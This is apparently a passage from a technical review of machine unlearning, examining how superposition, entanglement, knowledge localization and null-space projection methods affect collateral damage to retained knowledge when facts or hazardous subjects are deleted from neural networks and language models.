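- **Misaligned readout** occurs when the feature moves but later layers still read its old direction. After a rotation of 60 degrees, the old readout receives half the signal.

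Retraining the later layers can repair a misaligned readout if the feature has kept its full capacity. It cannot restore lost capacity.

Masip and colleagues worked out when these changes happen in a small linear model. The model adds up its feature vectors according to which features are present, and a "probe" vector w turns the sum into a prediction ŷ. Written in terms of the residual, the average training step for feature i is

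Δφ_i = −η · average[(ŷ − y) · f_i] · w

where f_i is the strength of the feature in the input and y is the target. In the best case, the new task does not use the old task's features at all, so f_i is always zero and the old vectors stay where they are. Weight decay is an exception, because it shrinks unused vectors too. In the worst case, the two tasks share features but draw opposite conclusions from them.

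Deletion is probably closer to the worst case, which matches the conflict between shared features and different rules in Shan and colleagues' theory.

The best case also assumes that training can adjust each feature vector separately. In a real layer the vectors depend on shared weights, so an update for one feature can change the vector of another feature that is absent from the training data. Masip and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence of this. When they produced the feature vectors with several linear layers instead of one, the model forgot old tasks even if successive tasks shared no features.

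Additional probes made forgetting worse when tasks shared features. Each probe shifts the active features, and in a space of m dimensions, p probes can leave as few as m − p dimensions in which a feature is unaffected. A language model with 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 vocabulary scores has more readouts than dimensions at its last layer, so there may be no unaffected dimensions there.

They then looked for the same changes in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. They followed features through training with a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared set of features from several versions of a model. As accuracy on old classes fell, the vectors of important features shrank, but the overlap between them stayed roughly constant. Rebuilding the output layer to match the moved features recovered accuracy for the first task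 but barely helped the others. Fading therefore seems to have caused most of the accuracy loss, although crosscoder features are only approximations and this was one small experiment. Overlap was higher in a variant with a single output layer for all classes.

If deletion also works mainly through fading, tests that track only the angles between features could miss it.

### Weak features with strong neighbours

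Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, used artificial data to find out which features fade. A fixed random network turned 50 known features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and a trainable encoder compressed these into nine dimensions in one setting and five in another. The encoder was trained on one task after another, each with its own features, with stored examples of earlier tasks mixed in.

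For each feature, they measured two quantities by feeding in that feature alone. Its strength R is the length of the encoder's response. Its superposition S is the sum of the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto its direction. They fitted an equation for how fast R changes, given R, S and the time since the feature first appeared.

Weak features that overlapped heavily with others lost strength fastest. Overlap made little difference to strong features, and was sometimes associated with slight growth in their strength. Features were most fragile soon after they first appeared. Sparser features overlapped more, but the extra overlap did not always lead to forgetting.

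Masip and colleagues' allocated capacity combines the two measures as C = R²/(R² + S). With S = 1, a feature of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2 and one of strength 2 has a capacity of 0.8. The vulnerable features are therefore those with little capacity, which depends on strength as well as overlap.

The two possible causes of damage discussed earlier, closeness to the forget set and weak storage, may therefore act together. But the evidence is indirect, because Wasilewski and colleagues measured the strength of the encoding, not whether the classifier still gave the right answer. The fitted equation also varied between runs, although its main terms kept the same signs.

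### Does orthogonality between parameters reach the features?

Some methods try to prevent interference by making the weight updates for different tasks orthogonal. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, argue that this orthogonality carries over poorly to features. They study fine-tuning on new tasks, but their argument would also apply to deletion.

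They start from an idealised layer in which each feature has its own row of "virtual" weights, pointing in the feature's direction. Two rows are then orthogonal exactly when their features are. Real weights do not separate so neatly, since each row responds to several features. The signals must also pass through a nonlinear function σ, which mixes updates that were separate before it. If two updates change the input to σ by δ_A and δ_B, the output contains the extra term

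σ″(z) · δ_A · δ_B

where z is the original input and σ″ is the curvature of σ there. Finally, once the protected directions span all m dimensions, projection leaves no update.

The last point follows from the geometry above, but we can't infer from the one-to-one link how a real update would rotate the features. Chen, Zhu and Wang prove that every linearised layer can be rewritten with one virtual row per feature. In their construction, the rows depend only on the feature directions and freely chosen scales, and everything specific to the layer goes into a second matrix, which writes the output. Training can therefore change the real layer without changing any virtual row.

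The size of the nonlinear term depends on the size of the updates. For GELU, a common choice of σ, with z = 0 and both changes equal to 0.1, the extra term is about 0.008, compared with a first-order change of 0.1. When both changes are 0.5, it is about 0.2, compared with 0.5. The term vanishes if δ_A is zero. Exact activation projection makes the deletion's δ zero on every retained input, so this objection does not affect its guarantee.

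Superposition does affect methods that only make two updates orthogonal to each other, but these methods also have a simpler flaw. If each update is an output direction times an input direction, v_A u_Aᵀ and v_B u_Bᵀ, their inner product is (v_A · v_B)(u_A · u_B). This is zero whenever the output directions are perpendicular, even if both updates respond to the same inputs. In that case, update A changes the layer's output on every input that task B uses. This can happen in a layer without superposition.

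Chen, Zhu and Wang also tested several methods by training three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on school mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on 44 general benchmarks afterwards.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with general data | 39.1% | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| KnOTS (orthogonal parameters) | 35.7% | 62.8% | 52.7% |
| DiFT (classed as gradient orthogonalisation) | 39.4% | 67.7% | 55.1% |
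| AEGIS (their own method) | 42.9% | 68.3% | 58.4% |

KnOTS did worst, but the comparison is unfair because its models trained only on mathematics before merging with the original model, while the ordinary models also trained on general data. DiFT stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning, so it offered little extra protection here.

AEGIS penalises changes in the output scores on general text, specifically in the gaps between the right word piece and its competitors, and does not directly constrain parameters or features. On Qwen, it reduced the number of cases in which a competitor newly overtook the right word piece from 2.3 million to 1.5 million. This is good evidence for controlling outputs directly, but not evidence that superposition caused the original damage, because the method would work the same way whatever had changed the scores.

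One proposed explanation for the damage is that narrow training data make features merge. If two features with perpendicular directions always appear together in the new data, a crowded layer can save space by storing both as one direction halfway between them. The layer then represents an input that contains only the first feature as if it contained half of each. A forget set on a single subject is narrow in this sense, so deletion might merge features too, but the measurements of output scores do not test whether it did.

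### Overlap between facts in real language models

For model editing, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, had already traced collateral damage to superposition. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat one weight matrix in a transformer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the activation that a subject such as "Vladimir Mayakovsky" produces, and the value is what the layer passes on about that subject. To give the key k_e a new value v_e, these methods choose the update that changes the stored values least. The value for another key k_j then moves by

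p · (v_e − Wk_e), where p = k_eᵀC⁻¹k_j / k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys. The second factor is the residual and p is the overlap, so the damage is again overlap times residual. Because an edit always has a nonzero residual, it leaves another fact undamaged only if p is zero.

Because of the inverse matrix C⁻¹, p is an inner product between "whitened" keys, which are rescaled to spread equally in every direction. If the keys are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as keys, whitening makes them orthogonal, however similar they were. An edit can then change one fact without changing the others. Interference is unavoidable only when the layer holds more keys than dimensions. The earlier lower bound then applies, and the average total interference is at least k/m − 1 for k keys.

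Hu, Cao and colleagues computed p for all pairs of 128 subjects in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, so a few pairs overlapped strongly. In the first layer of four models, p exceeded 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. According to the paper, editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French also makes the model give French for Bukovsky.

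They attribute such overlaps to closely related knowledge. Shared spelling is another possible cause, since both surnames end in "-ovsky" and the first layer has done little to combine a word with its context. The names in another pair with an overlap of 1.00, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", also share an ending. Shared spelling would help explain why damage sometimes reaches facts that have only a word in common with the forget set.

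Facts seem to overlap less in larger models. Part of the evidence is that the overlaps have higher kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values sit near the centre and a few lie far out. But kurtosis does not depend on scale, so it would stay the same if every overlap were ten times larger. The plotted distributions are better evidence because they narrow around zero in the larger models, although some pairs of facts could still overlap much more than most.

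In the two Llama-3 models where angles were compared, the keys were close to perpendicular after whitening, but the raw activations showed no such tendency. The figure of 1/4,096 calculated for a random feature may therefore underestimate the loss from a method that erases raw directions. However, a subject's activation combines many features, so the angles between activations don't directly measure how those features overlap.

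Later work supports the link between overlap and damage but does not settle the cause. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), the first edit in a sequence survived much less well when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one, as the formula predicts for nearly identical keys. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) presents three possible explanations for why repeated editing fails: superposition, matrices that stretch some directions far more than others, and excessively large parameter changes. All three could be partly right, since crowded keys can require large updates.

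AlphaEdit has the same problem, because its guarantee requires an exact null space, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out. No such space exists if the stored keys span every dimension.

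## Does shared structure cause the damage?

Shared structure probably causes part of the damage. When researchers trained small language models to keep biology apart from other subjects, deleting biology later did up to four times less harm to the models' other knowledge. This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement, the sharing of representations, pathways or parameters between unwanted and retained knowledge, makes deletion more harmful. Knowing which weights store the unwanted knowledge seems to help less, at least when other knowledge depends on the same weights.

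### Why earlier studies could not isolate the cause

A deletion involves a model, data and an algorithm. To test whether a model's entanglement causes damage, a researcher has to vary the entanglement while holding the data and the algorithm fixed. Wybitul and colleagues point out that earlier studies instead kept the model fixed and varied either the data or the algorithm.

Some studies did not measure entanglement separately from the damage. Maini and colleagues inferred "knowledge entanglement" from the fact that deleting knowledge of some of TOFU's invented authors also lowered scores on other material. Using entanglement to explain the damage is circular if the damage is the only evidence for it.

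Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured entanglement before deletion. They took each training image's embedding, which is the set of activations just before an image classifier's last layer, and computed

entanglement score = (V_R + V_F) / (½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²))

V_R and V_F are the average squared distances of the retain and forget embeddings from their own means, μ_R and μ_F, and μ is the mean of all the embeddings. The score is high when each set is spread out and the two means are close together. If the retain embeddings are the single numbers 0 and 2 and the forget embeddings are 4 and 6, the score is 0.5. If the forget embeddings are 1 and 3 instead, it rises to 8. Because the denominator uses only means, two sets with the same mean get an infinite score even if none of their points are near each other.

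Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues varied the score by sorting the training images by distance from μ and taking forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, the average scores at the three levels were 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every deletion method did worse as the score rose, and methods that assign wrong labels did especially badly at the highest level. They suggest that a wrong label on a deleted image also pulls its close neighbours in the retain set towards that label. This fits the earlier account of damage as overlap times residual.

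However, the three forget sets contained different images, and images far from the average may be unusual in other ways. The same researchers found that images the model has memorised more strongly are also harder to delete. Their measure of success combines accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, so a poor result can come from incomplete forgetting, collateral damage or both.

Other studies, including Sondej and Yang's, varied the algorithm. A new algorithm may disturb shared representations less, but it may also move the weights a shorter distance or remove less of the target knowledge.

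Correlations across individual facts are also hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues found that more entangled facts were less likely to be recalled after gradient ascent combined with a penalty on changes to other outputs, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25. After a different deletion method, the correlation between entanglement and recall stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. The sign of the correlation therefore depended on the deletion method, and both results concern facts marked for deletion, not facts the model was supposed to keep.

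### How training can keep knowledge apart

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, directs the updates from chosen training examples into a chosen part of the network. The full procedure adds parameters to the network, routes the unwanted learning into them, and removes them after training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) calls this procedure "expand-route-ablate".

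Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. In a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each transformer block for biology. Training then treated three groups of articles differently:

- For biology articles, the whole network makes the prediction, but the method sets the gradients of all unreserved parameters to zero. Only the reserved part learns from these articles.
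- For a random 10% of the other articles, the method switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- For the remaining 90%, training proceeds as usual and updates everything.

Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training removes most of the model's knowledge of biology. The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations instead of at the parameters. This altered the gradients of the parameters that were supposed to learn and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. In Shilov and colleagues' comparison, the original version ended training with losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

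### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking to vary how entangled the models were, and left the reserved parameters in place. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, applying the masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps and training normally before that. The forget set was biology, about 3.7% of the text. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent group, and all other subjects formed the retain group.

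To check that the models really differed, they took 1,024 test passages from each group, averaged the final-layer activations over each passage, and scaled the results to the same length. They then compared the groups in three ways:

- The entanglement score of Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues compares the spread within groups with the distance between their means.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the groups' averages after a transformation that also exposes differences in their shape.
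- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one group would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

More masking separated biology further from both other groups on all three measures. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models were closer to forming two clusters than a smooth scale. The adjacent and retain groups also moved apart, by a quarter to a third as much, although training treated them identically. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology.

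They then deleted biology from every model with three methods, none of which was given any information about the reserved weights. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the forget loss while training on the retain set, and pushes hardest on words the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set while driving the weights away from their original values. RMU misdirects internal activations. They ran each method five times at each of four to six settings, and compared the best trade-offs each model achieved. The table shows how many times greater the damage was in the unmasked model than in the most separated models when the forget loss had risen by 0.4.

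| Method | Damage to retain topics | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| WDR | about 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

WGA gives the clearest result, because its trade-offs split into the same two clusters as the measures of separation. With RMU, the model masked for 20% of its training did as well as the most separated ones, which entanglement does not explain. RMU also did so little damage to adjacent topics that any difference between models may have been too small to detect.

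No method trained on the adjacent topics, so the WGA result on those topics suggests that separation can protect knowledge missing from the retain set, although projection does not guarantee that protection.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. One candidate is where the knowledge is stored, since masking also concentrates biology in a small set of weights. Another is how well the models had learned biology. Shilov and colleagues found that a fully masked model, with its reserved part still in place, knew biology only as well as an ordinary model would after 85% less training. Weakly learned knowledge may be easier to delete without side effects, and measuring each model against its own starting loss does not rule this out. The experiment also repeated only the deletions five times, not the training, so the results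 for each level of masking come from a single trained model.

Ordinary models correspond to the unmasked end of this suite, where deletion did the most damage. An engineer cannot change how such a model was trained but can choose the deletion method, which made a larger difference than separation did. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained knowledge as WDR, but it may remove knowledge only shallowly. When Shilov and colleagues used RMU to delete biology from an ordinary model trained on Wikipedia, 50 steps of further training brought it back, compared with 350 steps for a masked model with its reserved part removed.

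Separating the knowledge in a finished model could also take a lot of training. The model masked for the last 40% of its steps stayed in the entangled cluster. However, the learning rate falls during training, so later steps change the weights less. A fresh run with a higher rate might separate the knowledge faster, but nobody has tested this on the suite.

### What separation costs

Shilov and colleagues expressed the damage from masking as lost training compute. A 10% penalty means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 10% less compute. After removing the reserved part, they compared masking with two filters that leave articles out of the training data.

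| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% |
| Filter out biology | −10% | 7% |
| Filter out biology and adjacent topics | −15% | 67% |

The filters had negative penalties on general knowledge because the freed compute went to training on other articles. On biology, the penalty was 99% for masking and 95% to 96% for the filters.

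The first filter is close to a retraining reference, so some of masking's 38% penalty would come with any removal of the biology articles. Some of the rest comes from more thorough removal rather than needless damage, because masking also suppresses the biology in medical articles, which the first filter leaves in the training data.

Full masking has a further drawback for a developer who wants to keep a full version of the model for trusted users, because it greatly slows the learning of biology. Loosening the masks reduced the biology penalty before removal from 85% to 30%. The penalty after removal was 88% with the looser masks, so more biology knowledge remained than with full masking.

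In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module in every layer. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off gave results close to those of training without that subject. In their test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, general performance stayed near that of an ordinary model. They warn that when unwanted and wanted abilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

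### When some of the labels are wrong

Masking depends on labels, but it tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole network learns from it. A masked network already handles biology mostly in its reserved part, so an unlabelled biology article produces its strongest relative updates there, an effect researchers call absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into shared weights by removing Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million word pieces, unlabelled. After removal, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 word pieces of Spanish, so the equivalent of 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the shared weights. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with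 up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though even the largest was tiny by current standards. Spanish is probably easier to separate from English than virology is from medicine, because almost every word differs.

Roland and colleagues tested a harder case, in which half the training data had no labels. After removal, their models performed as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute. Models trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model trained with 85%. Separate modules therefore removed more ability than filtering did, but much remained, some of it probably transferred from general text.

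Neither approach can undo sharing that already exists. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies routing to pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters by freezing them and training small added modules. This can isolate what the modules learn, but leaves the frozen weights as entangled as before.

### Does location matter more?

A rival idea is that deletion does less harm when it changes only the weights that store the unwanted knowledge. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) attributes the high retention of its method, MemFlex, to this targeting. MemFlex freezes parameters whose gradients align with retained knowledge.

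*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared MemFlex and two other ways of locating knowledge with random selection. In each case, NPO could change only 10% of the model's value vectors, the learned vectors that each feed-forward layer adds together to form its output. The score combines forgetting and retention over the whole run, and higher is better. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, random vectors scored 0.529 and the three methods scored 0.491 to 0.525. Random vectors also scored highest on a second model. The test may be slightly unfair to MemFlex and one of the other methods, which had to be adapted to work on value vectors.

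The methods might simply have looked in the wrong place, so the next experiment fixed the right place in advance:

1. Train a model on TOFU's retain set, updating all its parameters.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set. Whatever the model learns from the forget set must now depend on changes to these vectors.
3. Delete the forget set by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

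Changing the right vectors gave no reliable advantage. Across four deletion methods, two models and two scores, no p-value fell below 0.3. With NPO on Llama, changing the right vectors gave a score of 0.619, and changing the others gave 0.625. With only five runs per condition, a small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

This result is not evidence against entanglement as a cause. Training on the retain set had updated every parameter, including the chosen vectors, so restricting the deletion to those vectors did not isolate it from retained knowledge. For an ordinary model, the result suggests that even knowing exactly where the unwanted facts are stored may not protect the others if the same weights store both.

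In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models that store the forget set and the retain set in separate locations. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and trained each group's personal details into its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set. Training on general text still updated all the weights.

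Each deletion method was scored on how precisely it targeted the forget weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a model with 1 billion parameters, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored highest among existing methods, at 0.515. A comparison method that was given the right weights and changed only those scored 0.915. SimNPO removed the email addresses almost as well, but it reduced the model's general ability slightly more. The comparison method also leaked the fewest deleted addresses under an attack that trained the model further on other people's details. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack equally well.

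Separation may explain the comparison method's success just as well as location does, because the weights it changed had not been trained on the retained people. The main comparison also lacks the control that Lee, Hwang and colleagues used, a run that applies the same training objective to randomly chosen weights. In preliminary tests, some methods deleted poorly when both sets covered the same type of detail, such as email addresses, even though the answers were stored in different weights. The final benchmark therefore pairs different types of detail.

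Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, chose weights by their function instead. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they distinguished the layers that look up a fact about a subject from the later parts that turn the fact into an answer. They then changed the sports the models associated with certain athletes. Retraining on half of the original facts recovered about 20% of the other half when the edits targeted the lookup layers, and up to 63% when they targeted components chosen for their effect on the output. In a test with more varied facts, edits to the lookup layers also changed slightly fewer similar facts by mistake.

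Both findings can be right. Lee, Hwang and colleagues chose their random vectors from across the whole network, so both sets included vectors from every stage of processing. The stage at which an update acts may matter even if the exact weights do not. Guo and colleagues mostly replaced answers instead of deleting them, and the evidence that their edits lasted longer was clearer than the evidence that neighbouring facts were safer.

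Engineers have no record of where an ordinary model stores information, and Boglioni and colleagues warn that its memories may not have a compact location. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore uses evidence about location as one input when choosing which weights to update, and lets that choice change during the deletion.

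## How well do projection methods protect neighbouring knowledge in tests?

Adding projection to a deletion method usually raises scores on retained knowledge. The typical gain is small, and many of the largest gains come from methods that did heavy damage without projection. Weaker forgetting explains some, but not all, of the gains. Little is known about how much neighbouring knowledge benefits, because most tests use either general exams or the same retain set that was used to build the projection.

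### What the methods protect

Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU; Zhou and colleagues) and *PURGE* both project updates away from gradients of the retain loss. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) use the activations of retained text instead.

KUDA trains one weight matrix in each of four adjacent layers to push the internal representations of the texts to be forgotten away from their original directions. Wang and colleagues' method, UUE, inserts an extra square matrix into several middle layers and calculates most of the change with a formula. UUE leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the added matrices restores the deleted knowledge.

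| Method | What it protects | Where the protected directions come from |
|---|---|---|
| GU | The retain loss, in the last few transformer blocks and the output layer | Gradients from small retain batches, up to a fixed number per weight matrix |
| PURGE | The average retain loss | One gradient from one retain batch, recalculated at each step |
| KUDA | The responses of four layers to retained text | Retained activations, with a threshold on singular values |
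| UUE | The outputs of the added matrices for retained text | Retained activations, with a threshold on eigenvalues |

PURGE projects an update only if the update would raise the retain loss. Its guarantee against such increases holds only for plain gradient descent, but the experiments use momentum, which adds a share of earlier updates to each step. Those updates were safe for earlier retain gradients but may not be safe for the current one. PURGE also stops when the retain loss exceeds four or five times its starting value. This limit is loose in relative terms, but a well-trained classifier's loss starts close to zero, so the absolute increase it allows is small.

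GU computes its retain gradients from the KL divergence between the model's current and original predictions. These gradients are zero at the original model, so GU has no direction to protect until the first updates move the weights.

The term "null space" means something else in some methods. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) projects a layer's outputs away from the outputs that the forget set used to produce. It protects retained knowledge only with a penalty on changes to the outputs for 100,000 general entries. Because the projection applies to every output of the layer, a retained output with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a deleted one loses at least a quarter of its squared length, and the penalty cannot restore the lost part.

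### Projection in the optimiser's own geometry

GU tries to allow in advance for Adam's rescaling of each parameter's step. Write s for the number by which Adam divides a parameter's gradient. If momentum is ignored, the step for a gradient g changes the retain loss in proportion to

Σ g_r,i · g_i / s_i

where the sum runs over the parameters. The change is zero if g is orthogonal to the retain gradient g_r when each parameter has a weight of 1/s.

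The table uses the earlier gradients, (3, 4) for the forget loss and (4, 3) for the retain loss, with s equal to 1 for the first parameter and 2 for the second. It shows the change in each loss per unit of step size.

| Projection | Step after Adam's scaling | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 17 | 18 |
| Ordinary angles | (−0.84, 0.56) | −0.28 | −1.68 |
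| Weights of 1/s | (−0.51, 0.68) | 1.20 | 0 |
| Weights of 1/s² | (−0.29, 0.77) | 2.21 | 1.15 |

With ordinary angles, the step lowers the forget loss, when deletion should raise it. Weights of 1/s give the intended result. Zhou and colleagues name these weights in one experiment, but their description of the algorithm uses 1/s², which still raises the retain loss somewhat.

Their tests suggest that the choice of geometry matters less than projection itself. For SimNPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 for how easily the model reproduces the reference answers. On the forget set, projection lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.21 with ordinary angles and to 0.17 with Adam's geometry. On the retain set, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.76 with ordinary angles and to 0.78 with Adam's geometry.

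GU also restores some of the components that the projection removes. It is meant to restore those that help the retain loss, but the printed rule restores the harmful ones. It restores a protected direction when the gradients of the two training objectives have opposite signs along it, which is exactly when a step that improves forgetting raises the retain loss. With ordinary angles and a step size of 0.01, the rule would raise the retain loss in the two-parameter example by up to 0.035 and the forget loss by 0.053. If the experiments followed the printed rule, some of GU's forgetting came from directions that the projection should have removed.

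### Typical gains and headline gains

Zhou and colleagues tested GU on TOFU by adding it to eight deletion methods, using three Llama models and three sizes of forget set. They compared each method with and without GU in every setting, for a total of 72 comparisons. They report gains of up to 31% in retained extraction strength for SimNPO, but the median gain across all 72 comparisons was much smaller.

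| Benchmark | Retained score | Headline gain for SimNPO | Median gain across methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Extraction strength on the retain set | 0.19 (31%) | about 0.05 |
| MUSE | Overlap in wording with reference answers | 0.09 (17%) | about 0.005 |
| WMDP-cyber | MMLU accuracy | none reported | 0.2 points |

Retained extraction strength rose in 66 of the TOFU comparisons and fell in six. The gain depended heavily on the original method. On the 3-billion-parameter model with 10% of the authors deleted, GU raised the retained score for UNDIAL from 0.35 to 0.79 but did not change the score for weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which was already 0.64. CEU, a cross-entropy method, had reduced the model's overall usefulness score to zero, and GU raised it to 0.67.

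The headline result for WMDP-cyber is a 0.36% relative fall in accuracy on hazardous questions, from 41.9% to 41.8%. Accuracy was 44.5% before any deletion, so SimNPO had removed little of this knowledge, and GU removed hardly any more.

### Does projection cancel forgetting?

Zhou and colleagues argue that projection removes only the part of the deletion update that interferes with retained knowledge. They are answering the objection that projection protects this knowledge by weakening the deletion. If projection leaves nothing of the update, they attribute the lack of progress to a real conflict between deleting some knowledge and keeping the rest.

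But the part that remains can be small, as in the two-parameter example. Zhou and colleagues also cite the TOFU results as support, but the counts they give are for retention and usefulness. Forgetting itself improved in 38 comparisons, stayed the same in 13 and weakened in 21. Some of the unchanged cases already had the lowest score recorded, so the test could not detect further differences.

Weaker forgetting cannot explain the largest TOFU gains. When UNDIAL's retained score more than doubled, extraction strength on the forget set fell slightly, from 0.042 to 0.040. WMDP-cyber provides a clear example of the opposite:

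| WGA on WMDP-cyber | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 44.5% | 58.5% |
| Without GU | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| With GU | 38.2% | 55.0% |

GU preserved the model's general knowledge but also most of the hazardous knowledge. Without GU, scores on both were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the original deletion had ruined the model and was not a useful standard for comparison either.

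Fang and colleagues use an approximate null space because an exact one can block deletion. They count a direction as free if its singular value is below a threshold, τ. To set τ, they apply strong pressure to forget and lower τ until forgetting begins to fail. In their example, this happened at 0.001, so they chose 0.002. Their values were between 0.002 and 0.004 for most tests but reached 0.08 for the Harry Potter books. Lower thresholds improved retention and weakened forgetting, so τ controls the same trade-off as the weight on an ordinary retain loss.

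UUE was less sensitive to its threshold γ. Wang and colleagues varied γ a hundredfold while deleting 1% of TOFU's authors from Phi-1.5B, a small language model. The first two scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches the reference.

| Threshold γ | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.332 | 0.923 | 0.521 |
| 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.923 | 0.520 |
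| 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.908 | 0.504 |

The choice of layers mattered far more. Moving UUE's added matrices from the middle layers to the first six lowered the retained score from 0.923 to 0.672. The threshold is also hard to reuse on other data. UUE applies it to the sum over all retained activations instead of the average, so a larger retain set leaves fewer free directions at the same γ.

The number of protected directions made almost no difference to GU. With limits of 1, 8 and 32 directions per weight matrix, extraction strength on the forget set stayed at 0.12 and usefulness stayed between 0.59 and 0.60. A single protected direction is a tiny part of a large matrix, which may be why GU seldom blocks forgetting. But this also makes it unclear what produces the gains, since GU also changes how the retain gradient enters the update. Testing a projection away from random directions would help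 to separate these causes, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

*Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for removing visual knowledge, such as what a person looks like, from models that process both images and text. The method limits each layer's update to a fixed number of directions, those that the retained examples use least, instead of selecting directions with a threshold. This always leaves some room for an update, but the protection is weak if the retained examples still use those directions heavily.

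### Comparison with ordinary training on retained examples

Training on knowledge during the deletion can also protect it, and is simpler than projection. Fang and colleagues compared the two approaches at similar levels of forgetting, keeping each deletion loss the same and replacing the projection with a weighted retain loss. For WMDP, the forgetting score is accuracy on hazardous questions and the retained score is MMLU. For the Harry Potter books, both scores measure answers to questions about the material.

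| Benchmark and deletion loss | Forgetting, retain loss (lower is better) | Forgetting, projection (lower is better) | Retained, retain loss | Retained, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, KUDA's loss | 28.6 | 27.4 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| WMDP, RMU's loss | 28.2 | 27.5 | 51.9 | 51.2 |
| Harry Potter, KUDA's loss | 31.7 | 32.5 | 56.0 | 63.1 |
| Harry Potter, RMU's loss | 30.9 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

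With KUDA's own loss, projection retained 3 to 7 points more at about the same level of forgetting. With RMU's loss, it retained slightly less on WMDP, and on the books it did worse at both forgetting and retention. The benefit of projection therefore depends on the loss used with it. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to KUDA using different kinds of loss for forgetting and retention, while RMU uses the same kind for both.

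The comparison does not give both methods equal compute. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, one pass of training took about four and a half minutes without projection. With projection it took six minutes, plus twelve to collect and decompose the activations. Ordinary retain training could have completed about four passes in those 18 minutes. Some of the extra time came from moving matrices in and out of limited GPU memory, so better hardware would narrow the gap.

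The test of GU comes closer to equal compute, since adding GU lengthened a SimNPO run only from 226 seconds to 229–233. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare runs with and without GU at the same level of forgetting. They also left out other projection methods, arguing that decomposing large activation matrices would take too much computation for language models. KUDA's decompositions took 4 to 19 minutes for four layers, so at least a partial comparison now seems feasible.

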